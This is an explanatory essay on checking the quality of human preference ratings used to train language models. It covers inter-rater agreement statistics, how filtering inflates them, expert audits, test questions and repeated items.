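OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the raters who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. OpenAI had screened those raters with a test. A separate group that took no screening test and produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. A screening test therefore does not necessarily make raters agree more.

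For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic deliberately did not select crowdworkers by agreement. Its researchers instead spot-checked the workers' writing, on the theory that people who wrote well would judge well, and hoped that varied opinions would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily filtered dataset. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* interprets Anthropic's approach as using raters as evidence about what is helpful, whereas OpenAI used raters to extend its researchers' own judgement. If Anthropic did want that kind of evidence, some of the disagreement was welcome.

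Agreement also depends on how the task is worded. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness in a single question. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

More recent figures cover a wide range:

- Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course re-rate 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, two people to a pair. They made the same choice on 59% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.
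- *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% among human raters on 300 samples, and gives 60% to 75% as the usual range in earlier work.
- In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the authors rated 200 comparisons and agreed on 78.0%, with a kappa of 0.527.
- *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers score 900 single responses. Comparing each worker with the average of the others gave an alpha of 0.320, with a confidence interval from 0.296 to 0.344.
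- *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports around 80% in a double-blind check of legal preference pairs.

Agreement rates are a poor basis for ranking these projects by quality. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters agreed 59% of the time, but they had three options, including "no preference", so chance agreement was below the 50% of a coin flip. The labels were 43% for one response, 37% for the other and 20% for neither, and raters choosing at random in those proportions would match 36% of the time. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either response, agreement rises to 81%. Researchers who rated comparisons for their own paper presumably also shared more background than students do.

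Agreement estimates are also less precise when they come from fewer items. The 95% margin of error on an agreement rate A from n independent items is about 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n). The LegalRewardBench check covered 5% of 1,331 pairs, or about 67, so its 80% agreement rate has a margin of roughly ten points either way. A margin of three points at the same rate would require nearly 700 pairs. The margin for kappa is larger because the formula divides by 1 − P_e. For the 200 comparisons with a kappa of 0.527, the interval is roughly 0.40 to 0.65.

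Expectations of agreement between raters should also allow for raters who contradict their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same side only 68.0% of the time.

### Why 0.6 is only a convention

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. Such bands usually follow a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977, and James notes that the thresholds are "not universally accepted". The labels are also used inconsistently. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call a kappa of 0.17 "moderate" and one of 0.30 "fair", although "fair" ranks below "moderate" on the usual scale.

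The larger problem is that a fixed cut-off penalises raters who are given items on which careful people disagree. In the effort model with balanced labels, kappa equals η²(2p − 1)². Even raters who consider every item can reach a cut-off of 0.6 only if at least 89% of careful people would choose the same response. On pairs where careful people split 80/20, these raters score 0.36 and fail, while two raters who always pick the longer response score 1 and pass.

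Small samples also make it harder to tell whether agreement meets a cut-off, as the interval from 0.40 to 0.65 shows. James mentions a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on replication, in which a team repeats the annotation and compares the results. A team could similarly ask a few well-paid, unhurried raters to label the same items and treat their agreement as the level to aim for. This benchmark would at least reflect how contentious those items are.

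### How agreement gets manufactured

Projects can raise agreement without improving a single judgement, most simply by making raters settle their differences. The two careful raters described earlier are each right on 80 of 100 pairs. They are both right on 64, both wrong on 4 and split on 32. Recorded agreement reaches 100% if the project sends the 32 disputed pairs back until the raters agree. If the more stubborn rater wins each dispute and is right half the time, the final labels are right on 64 + 16 = 80 pairs, the same as before. If discussion always uncovers the better response, the labels are right on 96. Recorded agreement is 100% in both cases, so the team should calculate agreement from the labels that raters gave before they talked.

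Shared AI suggestions also raise agreement, even without discussion. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, five raters tagged each quotation from community conversations in New York with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Without assistance, all five applied only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. When the interface highlighted those tags in advance, this rose to 38%. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19 when raters saw the suggestions as text.

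This also makes the AI look better. The researchers scored GPT-4's tags against the majority human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and superfluous tags. The same model scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. A developer who tested the model against the assisted labels would partly be comparing it with its own answers.

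AI labels tend to agree with one another. In *TaP*, different language models agreed on more than 90% of samples, so two raters who secretly paste their work into a chatbot may look unusually reliable. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project found that AI labels produced with human guidance matched its original human labels more often than new human labels did. AI labelling with human guidance may be more accurate than a second group of people, but some of the match could come from a common source, because the project let its human raters consult chatbots.

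Filtering is the most common method, and it can produce perfect agreement even when the labels contain no information. Suppose five raters flip a coin to label each pair. With only two possible labels, at least three of the five must match, so a team that keeps the three most similar labels for each pair will always record perfect agreement.

Real raters don't answer at random, but filtering out their disagreements still raises measured agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, unusually, reports agreement both before and after filtering. The weighted kappa of its raw preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the closest three ratings for each pair and dropped widely split pairs, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs with an average near zero. The last step discards a pair scored −1, −1 and +1, where two raters slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers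 the other. For the newer *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 and credit it to strict recruitment, quality control and the same kind of filtering. They give no figure for the raw ratings, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

Filtering can also remove all of a worker's labels. Yu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to read posts on X (formerly Twitter) and judge how long each author would stay in the city they posted from. They collected five labels per post. For each batch, they estimated every worker's competence, discarded all labels from the lowest-scoring worker and recalculated alpha, repeating these steps until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, and posts kept an average of 2.5 labels each after all filtering.

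That stopping rule guaranteed an alpha above 0.6 for every batch they kept. The competence estimates came from MACE, a statistical method that judges workers largely by how well their labels fit with everyone else's, so a well-informed worker who disagreed with the others could be dropped.

Yu and colleagues also obtained labels from six language models, dropped the two with the lowest agreement, and compared the combined AI labels with the combined human ones. By their published percentages, the two sets matched on only 36% of posts. Chance would have produced 46%, given how often each set used each label, so kappa is about −0.17. On nearly a third of posts, the AI label had the author staying more than 30 days and the human label less than 24 hours. Wherever the two sets differed, at least one was wrong, even though the researchers had filtered both for internal agreement. A team that stopped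 at an alpha of 0.68 would have missed this conflict, but Yu and colleagues noticed it, traced it to four causes and discarded the posts they could not resolve.

### The case for filtering

Teams should still discard some labels. Yu and colleagues rejected about 30% of the crowdworkers' labels because they failed basic checks or looked like random clicking, and training a model on such labels helps nobody. Filtering by agreement is an easy way to catch these workers when most of the others are careful, because workers who answer at random match other people less often.

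There is also a good argument for dropping sincere disagreement from training data. When raters split evenly on a pair, its label gives a reward model almost no information about which response people prefer, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* defends its exclusions by arguing that such pairs may add noise. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that removing the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement raised strict agreement from 59% to 67% and weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.64. They consider the remaining data high quality, and the loss of items is modest.

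For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues excluded about half of all annotations. A reward model trained on the rest picked the better response in 88.8% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same base model scored 66.1% after training on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one rater per response, and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's data. These results suggest that careful collection improves reward models, but they don't show how much the exclusions contributed, because HelpSteer2 also had newer responses, clearer guidelines and more raters per item. The HelpSteer3 team also now considers RewardBench too easy and distorted by quirks in its response pairs.

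The defence justifies training on filtered data, but not using the filtered coefficient as proof that the raters were careful, because filtering would have raised the coefficient whether or not they were. A reader needs to know the agreement before and after filtering and the share of labels removed.

Filtering out pairs that raters disagree about is also harder to justify when the ratings are used to test a finished model. Suppose a new model wins 300 of 600 close pairs and 240 of 400 clear ones against another model, for an overall win rate of 54%. Dropping the close pairs would raise its win rate to 60%, even though neither model had changed.

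## Checking a sample of ratings against experts

In an audit, an expert judges a sample of the pairs a rater has finished, and the quality team counts how often the two made the same choice. Because the expert doesn't use the raters' shortcuts, this can expose one that they all share, such as always picking the longer response, which their agreement with one another can't reveal.

In an audit, an expert judges a sample of pairs without seeing the rater's labels. The team then records how often the expert and rater agree, compares that rate with a threshold it set in advance, and acts if the rater or batch falls short. Mistakes in drawing the sample or hiding the labels are especially harmful because checking more pairs doesn't correct them.

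### Drawing the sample

The team should draw the sample at random after the ratings arrive, so that every rating has the same chance of selection and no rater knows which ones an expert will see. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) found that teams often choose sample sizes ad hoc and make them too small. They found few projects that published an error rate, and none of those gave a margin of error.

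A vendor that chooses the sample can improve its score without falsifying anything. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, and experts would reject 2% of ratings on the easy pairs and 20% on the hard ones. The true rejection rate is 11%. If the vendor submits four easy pairs for every hard one, the audit will find a rate of about 5.6%, however many pairs the experts check. Using software to pick out likely mistakes creates the opposite bias, making the error rate look too high. It is a good way to find errors to fix, but Klie and colleagues warn that it gives an unreliable estimate of how common errors are.

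Even a random sample can contain too few of the items most likely to be rated badly. If a time cap makes raters skim long pairs, and long pairs are a tenth of the batch, a sample of 50 will include about five of them. The team can draw separate samples of long and short pairs, then weight the results by each group's share of the batch.

How experts are chosen and paid may also affect whether they report honestly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Unannounced repeat measurements showed that 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a random 20% of readings repeated. In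 the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered most, and results from pollution audits may not apply to ratings. But a vendor that selects, pays and can drop the experts who grade its work has the same conflict of interest as those plants. A developer could avoid it by hiring the experts itself and having other experts repeat some of their checks.

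### Hiding the first label

An expert who sees the rater's choice tends to agree with it more often. In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and only some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they couldn't see that decision and in 33.0% if they could. The researchers did not randomly assign centres to hide decisions, so other differences between centres may explain part of the gap.

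In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues had trained students correct grammatical labels on 360 sentences. Some labels came from people and some from two computer programs. The programs scored almost the same against the corrected human labels, 82.3% and 82.1%. Against the students' corrections of the first program's labels, the first program scored 89.2% and the second 84.9%. The second program scored higher than the first when students had corrected the second's labels. Where the corrected human labels and the corrected program labels differed, other students who did not know the source of either mostly preferred the human-based version.

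The audit form can add to this bias. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested carbon emission figures against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. An audit form that requires a written explanation only for disagreement similarly tempts the expert to agree. It's better to give the expert the original task, require the same amount of writing for every response, and let a computer compare the labels.

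The form should hide the rater's name too, at least when experts and raters know each other. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that radiologists who routinely review one another's work report far fewer disagreements than blinded studies, which can find disagreement rates of 30% or more. Some researchers think this is because reviewers are reluctant to criticise colleagues, but the blinded studies also tend to include more abnormal scans, which leave more room for disagreement.

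### What agreement with an expert measures

In the effort-rate model, a rater considers a share η of pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Let p be the probability that this rater would choose Response 2 after considering a given pair, and let p_e be the same probability for the expert. Liu and colleagues define

c = 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

and write c̄ for the average of c over all pairs. The chance that rater and expert agree is then

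P(agree) = (1 + c̄η) / 2

The value of c̄ is 1 if a careful rater and the expert would always choose the same response. It is near 0 if most pairs are close calls, and negative if the two have opposite tastes. If the expert is certain about every pair and a careful rater would side with the expert 95% of the time, c̄ = 4 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the careful rater would side with the expert only 65% of the time, c̄ = 0.3.

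An audit measures only the product of c̄ and η. With c̄ = 0.9, a rater who considers 80% of pairs (η = 0.8) agrees with the expert 86% of the time. A rater who considers every pair (η = 1) but whose tastes differ a little more from the expert's (c̄ = 0.72) agrees equally often. The team can tell these two cases apart only if it can estimate c̄ independently, for instance by asking a few unhurried raters to label the same pairs.

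The number of pairs needed depends heavily on c̄. Let A₁ be the agreement rate expected from a careful rater and A₀ the rate expected from a careless one. A standard approximation for the sample size is

n = [(1.645 × √(A₁(1 − A₁)) + 0.842 × √(A₀(1 − A₀))) / (A₁ − A₀)]²

The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of careful raters, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a careless one (80% power). The team needs about 52 pairs to distinguish 95% agreement from 86% when c̄ = 0.9, but about 1,580 pairs to distinguish 65% from 62% when c̄ = 0.3.

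| c̄ | Agreement if η = 1 | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Pairs to catch η = 0.8 | Pairs to catch η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 86% | 52 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 74% | 290 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 62% | 1,580 | 260 |

Audits are therefore cheap when raters are very careless or the pairs are clear, and expensive otherwise. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 pairs in a 40-hour week for $600, and an expert paid $60 an hour takes four minutes to check each pair, which costs $4. Checking 52 pairs costs $208 and takes about three and a half hours. Checking 1,580 would cost more than $6,300, over ten times the rater's pay, and would require more pairs than the rater labelled. Checking all 1,000 would catch a rater with η = 0.8 only about 63% of the time.

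The formula also shows how much an audit can overstate a rater's effort when the expert can see the rater's label. Suppose an expert would disagree with a rater on 14% of pairs, but accepts the rater's choice on a third of those after seeing it. Recorded agreement then rises from 86% to nearly 91%. With c̄ = 0.9, the rater's effort appears to be 0.9 when it is 0.8.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a limit on how well any method of inspecting these labels can do. An inspector can pass a careless rater or fail a careful one, and the probabilities of these two errors must add up to at least ½ × e^(−nD), where n is the number of pairs inspected and D measures how much the two raters' labels differ statistically. When comparing η = 1 with η = 0.8, this minimum falls to 10% after 55 pairs if every pair splits careful people 90/10. It takes about 430 pairs if the split is 70/30, and about 8,000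 if it is 55/45.

They applied this minimum to four preference datasets. For PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, they had to inspect 100 to 500 items per rater to bring the minimum down to a level they considered reasonable. Skywork needed far fewer because one response is clearly better in most of its pairs. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the inspector knows exactly what share of careful people would prefer each response. A real expert who records only whether they agree with the rater would need to inspect more items.

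Liu and colleagues conclude that such audits are infeasible when each rater produces about 1,000 labels a week, because a company that could afford so many expert checks could hire the experts to do the rating instead. They prefer to show raters some items twice. But their conclusion applies to checking every rater every week to detect a modest drop in effort. A monthly audit to find raters who guess half the time is affordable even on moderately difficult pairs.

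### What a failed audit should trigger

With 52 clear pairs per rater (c̄ = 0.9), a team might flag anyone who disagrees with the expert six or more times. This rule flags 4.5% of careful raters and 75% of those with η = 0.8. The second figure is slightly below the intended 80% because the cutoff must be a whole number of disagreements.

If ten of a project's 100 raters are careless in this way, the rule flags seven or eight of them along with four careful raters, so about a third of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. Weekly audits make this worse, because a careful rater has a 37% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks.

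After a single failure, the team should therefore check a second random sample before dismissing the rater. Only 0.2% of careful raters would fail twice in a row, while 57% of careless ones would. The team should also read the disputed pairs before relabelling a rater's work, because a rater with relevant knowledge may be right and the expert wrong. Harsh penalties may also lead raters who know the threshold to start guessing what the expert wants.

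### Batches, individual raters and the whole workforce

A team deciding whether to accept a batch of ratings needs to check a random sample drawn from all the raters' work. Klie and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, checking 100 estimates the error rate with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Checking 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points.

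If the team only needs to accept or reject the batch, it can stop checking earlier. In acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, it sets an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one before inspecting. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a dataset of sentences in which annotators had marked names, with errors in 6.4% of sentences. With the acceptable rate set at 2% and the unacceptable rate at 5%, a plan with a fixed sample required 278 inspections, while one that checked sentences one at a time until the result was clear needed 98 on average. The shorter check doesn't produce a precise error rate. Both plans assume that the inspector can recognise an error, so they are better suited to checking for wrong drug doses than to checking preferences between two poems.

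The team can learn little about individual raters from a batch sample, since 200 checks spread across 100 raters come to two per person. To catch each rater with η = 0.8 on clear pairs, the team would need about 52 checks per person, or 5,200 in all. On pairs with c̄ = 0.3, it would need 158,000 in all.

Pooling the checks across raters can reveal a change that affects everyone. Suppose the project cuts its time limit and the effort rate of all 100 raters falls from 1 to 0.8. With c̄ = 0.3, their expected agreement with the expert falls from 65% to 62%. If the expert checks 16 pairs from each rater, an individual audit would detect the change less than 10% of the time, while pooling all 1,600 checks would detect it 80% of the time.

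That calculation assumes the team already knows that agreement used to be 65%. If the team has to estimate the earlier rate from another sample, it needs about 3,200 pairs from before the change and 3,200 from after, or 32 per rater each time. This is still a small fraction of what individual audits would require.

The pooled audit can also reveal a shortcut that spreads among raters. In the earlier example, raters began judging half of their pairs by length and their accuracy fell by ten points. Comparing their ratings with those of an expert who reliably picked the better response would show this fall.

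The pooled rate could also fall because the new pairs are harder or because a stricter expert has taken over. The team can check for harder pairs by comparing similar prompts. It can rule out a change in the experts by having the same people judge old and new pairs, shuffled together with their dates hidden.

The pooled rate also doesn't show which raters changed. Agreement could fall to 62% because all 100 raters became slightly less careful, or because 20 stopped reading and the other 80 were as careful as before. Two further audits of 65 pairs per rater would help distinguish these cases. About 13 raters would fail both audits if 20 had stopped reading, but only about two would if everyone had become slightly less careful. In that second case, the team would do better to look at the new time limit than at individual raters.

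### Experts are raters too

These calculations assume the expert is careful, but experts also have deadlines and may rush. If the expert considers only a share η_e of the pairs, agreement becomes (1 + c̄ηη_e) / 2. With c̄ = 0.9, a fully careful rater checked by an expert with an effort rate of 0.8 scores 86%. A rater with an effort rate of 0.8 would get the same score from a fully careful expert, so the team might blame the rater for the expert's skimming.

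Calling raters experts does not guarantee effort or knowledge. A Google project at Scale AI called "Bulba Experts" was supposed to employ authorities in relevant fields, according to Futurism, but contributors reportedly submitted gibberish.

Careful, well-qualified experts can also disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to score 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in scores come from the responses and near 0 when they come from the scorers or from chance. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where developers most need a dependable check.

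Their differences were also consistent, with average gaps between psychiatrists of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews revealed three approaches. One put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that may match nobody's clinical view. Three psychiatrists can't represent their profession, and they judged isolated replies without the history a clinician would normally have. But a typical audit gives its experts no more context, and often uses only one.

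Experts can agree well on one question about a set of responses and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 examples of emotional support from AI models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement (interval 0.04 to 0.64). An audit that used either expert's endorsement scores as an answer key would fail many raters for disagreeing with one person's opinion.

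Teams can measure this problem with blind double audits, in which a second expert judges some of the same pairs without seeing the rater's label or the first expert's. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison. Three of its authors each made 1,050 judgements of conversations. They sometimes disagreed, so the paper uses agreement among the experts as the benchmark for other raters instead of treating expert labels as the truth.

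Suppose two experts agree with each other on 82% of pairs and a rater agrees with them on 74%. If careful raters and experts have similar tastes, the team can estimate

η / η_e = (2 × 0.74 − 1) / (2 × 0.82 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75

The rater's effort rate is therefore three quarters of the experts', which means 0.75 if the experts considered every pair and 0.6 if they considered 80% of them. The team can't tell from the double audit which case is true, but the audit does keep them from blaming the rater for the whole 26% disagreement rate. The audit also needs a fairly large sample. With 200 double-checked pairs, the experts' 82% agreement rate has a margin of error of about five points, and that alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.90.

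A modest number of repeated checks can correct for experts' mistakes when a correct answer exists. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (Äijö, Elgort and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 radiologists who each misread 17% of scans, and reviewers who made mistakes at similar rates. Counting every disagreement with a single reviewer as the radiologist's error overstated the error rate by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers then had three reviewers judge each of 300 scans and used the pattern of disagreements to estimate how often a reviewer's objection was right. In one common type of dispute, the reviewer was right only 60% of the time and the original radiologist 34%; both were wrong in the remaining 6%. Applying these estimates to single reviews of the other scans turned the 9.4-point overstatement into a 0.6-point understatement, without increasing the total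 of 9,000 reviews.

That simulation assumed that each scan had a true grade, so it would not help with the psychiatrists, whose disagreements reflected different ideas of good care. When experts differ in this way, a rater's score depends partly on who checks the work. If a careful rater has c̄ = 0.9 with one expert and 0.5 with another, the same work would score 95% with the first and 75% with the second. Assigning experts to pairs at random, so that both check some of each rater's work, would bring the expected score to 85% for every careful rater with those tastes. A rater who shared the second expert's views would no longer lose work just because the first expert happened to do the checking.

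## Test questions, repeated items and time records

An expert check costs $4 a pair in the earlier example, so few teams can afford enough checks to monitor every rater. Other checks cost much less because they are mostly automated. A team can plant pairs with known answers, show a rater the same pair twice, look at how long each rating took, or compare the ratings with an AI model's. Each check misses some faults. For instance, a rater who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent on repeated pairs.

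### Test questions

A test question is a pair for which the team already knows the better response. If a careful rater gets 98% of these right, a rater with an effort rate of 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 88% right. With 36 test questions, a team that flags anyone who makes three or more mistakes will catch about 80% of such raters and wrongly flag 3.5% of careful ones. At 60 cents a pair, the extra ratings cost $21.60 per rater. An expert also has to settle the answers once for the whole project.

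Two test questions are far less useful. Flagging anyone who misses either one catches 22% of raters with η = 0.8, and a quarter of raters who flip a coin on every pair still pass.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test questions should have clear answers and look like the ordinary items. They use a reward model to find suitable pairs. If the model gives a probability P that people would prefer the first response, its certainty is

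c = 2 × |P − ½|

Certainty is 0 when the model predicts an even split and 1 when it gives one option a probability of 1. The team selects the pairs with the highest certainty and, ideally, has experts remove any bad ones.

To test the method, the researchers recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and asked them to choose the safer of two responses. Each rater judged seven ordinary pairs and two test questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both test questions right. For 45 raters, the test questions were the two pairs for which the reward model's confidence was highest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

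| Type of test question | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, passed | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| "Select this response" | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions were better at separating good raters from poor ones, which makes sense because anyone who reads the sentence added to the other questions can obey it without comparing the responses. But the two gaps differ by only four points, and each person judged only seven ordinary pairs. The margin of error on that difference would be roughly ten points even if half of each group had passed.

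Liu, Cai and colleagues also suggest that realistic questions may encourage raters to be more careful. The gaps between people who passed and people who failed can't show this, because both groups worked under the same conditions. Higher accuracy across all 45 people who saw realistic questions would be better evidence.

### What clear questions leave out

Using only clear pairs as test questions leaves the hard pairs unmonitored. The rater in the time-cap example considered every short pair and labelled every long one at random. If all her test questions are short, she gets 98% of them right and the team never learns about her 500 random labels. Long test questions would fix this, but the team can't test her on close calls the same way, because a pair on which careful people split 60/40 has no right answer.

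The Prolific experiment doesn't show whether the raters who passed would also do better on harder pairs, because its ordinary pairs were also fairly clear. The researchers kept only those where a reward model gave the expected response a probability above 90%.

Test questions chosen by a reward model may also fail to catch raters who always pick the longer response. A reward model trained on ratings that favour long answers could be most confident about pairs in which the longer response scores higher. If the longer response is correct in nine out of ten test questions, a rater who always picks it gets 90%, slightly more than the rater who considers 80% of pairs. The team can avoid this by choosing questions so that the shorter response is correct in half of them. The rater who always picks the longer response would then get 50%.

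Errors in the answer key can make careful raters look less careful. On most of the six datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues tried, the reward model matched more than 90% of the recorded human choices in the tenth of pairs where its predictions were most certain. Some of the mismatches were probably human mistakes. If a tenth of the answers in a key were wrong, a careful rater would score 88%, the same as a rater with η = 0.8 and a correct key. Experts should therefore review the questions first.

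The source of the answer key also matters when a careful rater lacks specialist knowledge. A test question that includes a wrong drug dose can reveal this lack if a pharmacist wrote the key. A key built from other non-specialists' choices would probably contain the same mistake.

Raters can also learn to recognise test items and take care only on those.

Even raters who can't recognise test questions may adjust their effort to the pass mark. With only a few questions, bad luck can cost a rater the bonus, so it's worth working somewhat above the mark. With hundreds, a rater can aim just above it and still pass almost every time. Liu, Cai and colleagues calculate that the risk of missing the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n, if effort were fixed above the mark, but falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when the rater adjusts. By that formula, going from 25 questions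 to 100 divides the risk by about 2.4. The team should therefore set the pass mark at the effort it wants, not at the minimum it would tolerate.

### A check that most people failed

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels. The workers could compare each description with the longer text the AI had based it on. Each worker judged eight ordinary descriptions and two with obvious planted mistakes, such as a view across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Workers who passed these checks earned £12.60 an hour instead of £8, but only 24% passed.

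Dismissing everyone who failed would have left about 30 people and might have punished some of those who failed for a badly designed task. Workers often marked too much. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse when the source text was long. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as wrong.

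The same paper used an earlier set of ratings in which people only had to say what kind of error, if any, each description contained. About two thirds passed the single attention check. Having two checks instead of one doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. If the two checks were independent and equally hard, a 24% pass rate on both would mean a 49% pass rate on each, still well below two thirds. A low pass rate across a project is therefore a reason to look at the task before blaming the raters.

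Two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, also passed the check that most of the workers failed, so a worker who pasted the task into either one could have earned the bonus. o3-mini passed even though it severely under-reported errors in the rest of the data, so passing an easy check was little evidence of how well it handled subtler mistakes. Pairs that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for chatbots too, so they are a poor way to catch raters who submit a chatbot's verdict.

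### Repeated pairs

Repeated pairs need no answer key. The team shows a rater some pairs a second time, days later if possible, and counts how often they make the same choice. Liu and colleagues, whose effort-rate model appeared earlier, propose this as an alternative to expert checks. Their formula is

P(same choice) = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

Here δ (delta) measures honest inconsistency. People sometimes change their minds about close calls, so a rater who considers a pair makes the same choice again with probability 1 − δ/2, while a rater who chooses at random does so half the time.

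With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of choices, and a rater with η = 0.8 repeats 86%. The expert audit of clear pairs gave the same percentages, so the team again needs about 52 pairs to tell the two raters apart. At 60 cents each, the repeats cost $31, compared with $208 for the expert. Repeats also don't require the rater's tastes to match anyone else's.

The saving depends on δ being small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people chose between chatbot answers to their own past queries, and repeated only 68.0% of their choices after three days. If they were all fully careful, δ was 0.64. At that δ, a careful rater would repeat 68% of choices and one with η = 0.8 would repeat 64.4%. The team would need about 1,060 repeats to tell the two raters apart, more than the 1,000 pairs the rater labels in a week.

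The 68% would also fit raters with δ = 0.1 who considered only 40% of the pairs. As with c̄ in an expert audit, the team needs a separate estimate of δ to tell the two explanations apart.

The estimate from this study is also imprecise. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points, so δ for fully careful raters could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.85. The uncertainty is even larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The scale also included "about the same", so a person who answered at random the second time would have matched less than half the time. The formula is meant for two options, so it somewhat understates how consistent these people were.

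Repeating only pairs on which raters expressed a firm preference may help. People who first called a response "much better" chose the same side again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% after "slightly better". If careful raters are assumed to repeat their choice 73.9% of the time, the number of repeats needed falls to about 540. That is still a lot, and the check would leave out pairs on which raters felt less sure.

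The formula assumes that a rater makes the same effort both times they see a pair. If lapses were independent, a rater with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 would repeat 79% of choices instead of 86%, and about 20 repeats would be enough to catch them. The formula also assumes that raters don't remember their earlier choices. If the same rater remembered and copied 30% of them, their repeat rate would rise from 86% to 90%, and their estimated effort from 0.8 to 0.89. A gap of several days between the two ratings makes this less likely.

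Repeated items don't catch a shortcut that a rater uses every time. Someone who always picks the longer response will pick it again next week. The earlier rater who read "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "actionable" will also repeat their choices. Raters who paste pairs into a chatbot will look consistent too if it usually gives the same verdict.

Swapping the order of the responses when a pair is repeated also catches raters who always pick whichever response appears first. They contradict themselves on every swapped pair, while a rater who chooses at random still matches their earlier choice about half the time. A repeat rate near zero is therefore a clearer warning than one near 50%, which could also come from a careful rater facing close calls. Repeat rates also help explain disagreement, but for measuring effort they work best on fairly clear pairs, as expert checks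 do.

### Why fast ratings are not always careless

Time records cost almost nothing if the rating software already keeps them. The simplest rule rejects any rating that took less than a set time. The two lisinopril answers take about two minutes to read, so a two-second rating can't be based on both. A one-minute minimum would exclude that rating, but also some good ones. If one answer began by telling the man to double his dose, a careful rater could dismiss it after a sentence and need only twenty seconds for the other, shorter answer.

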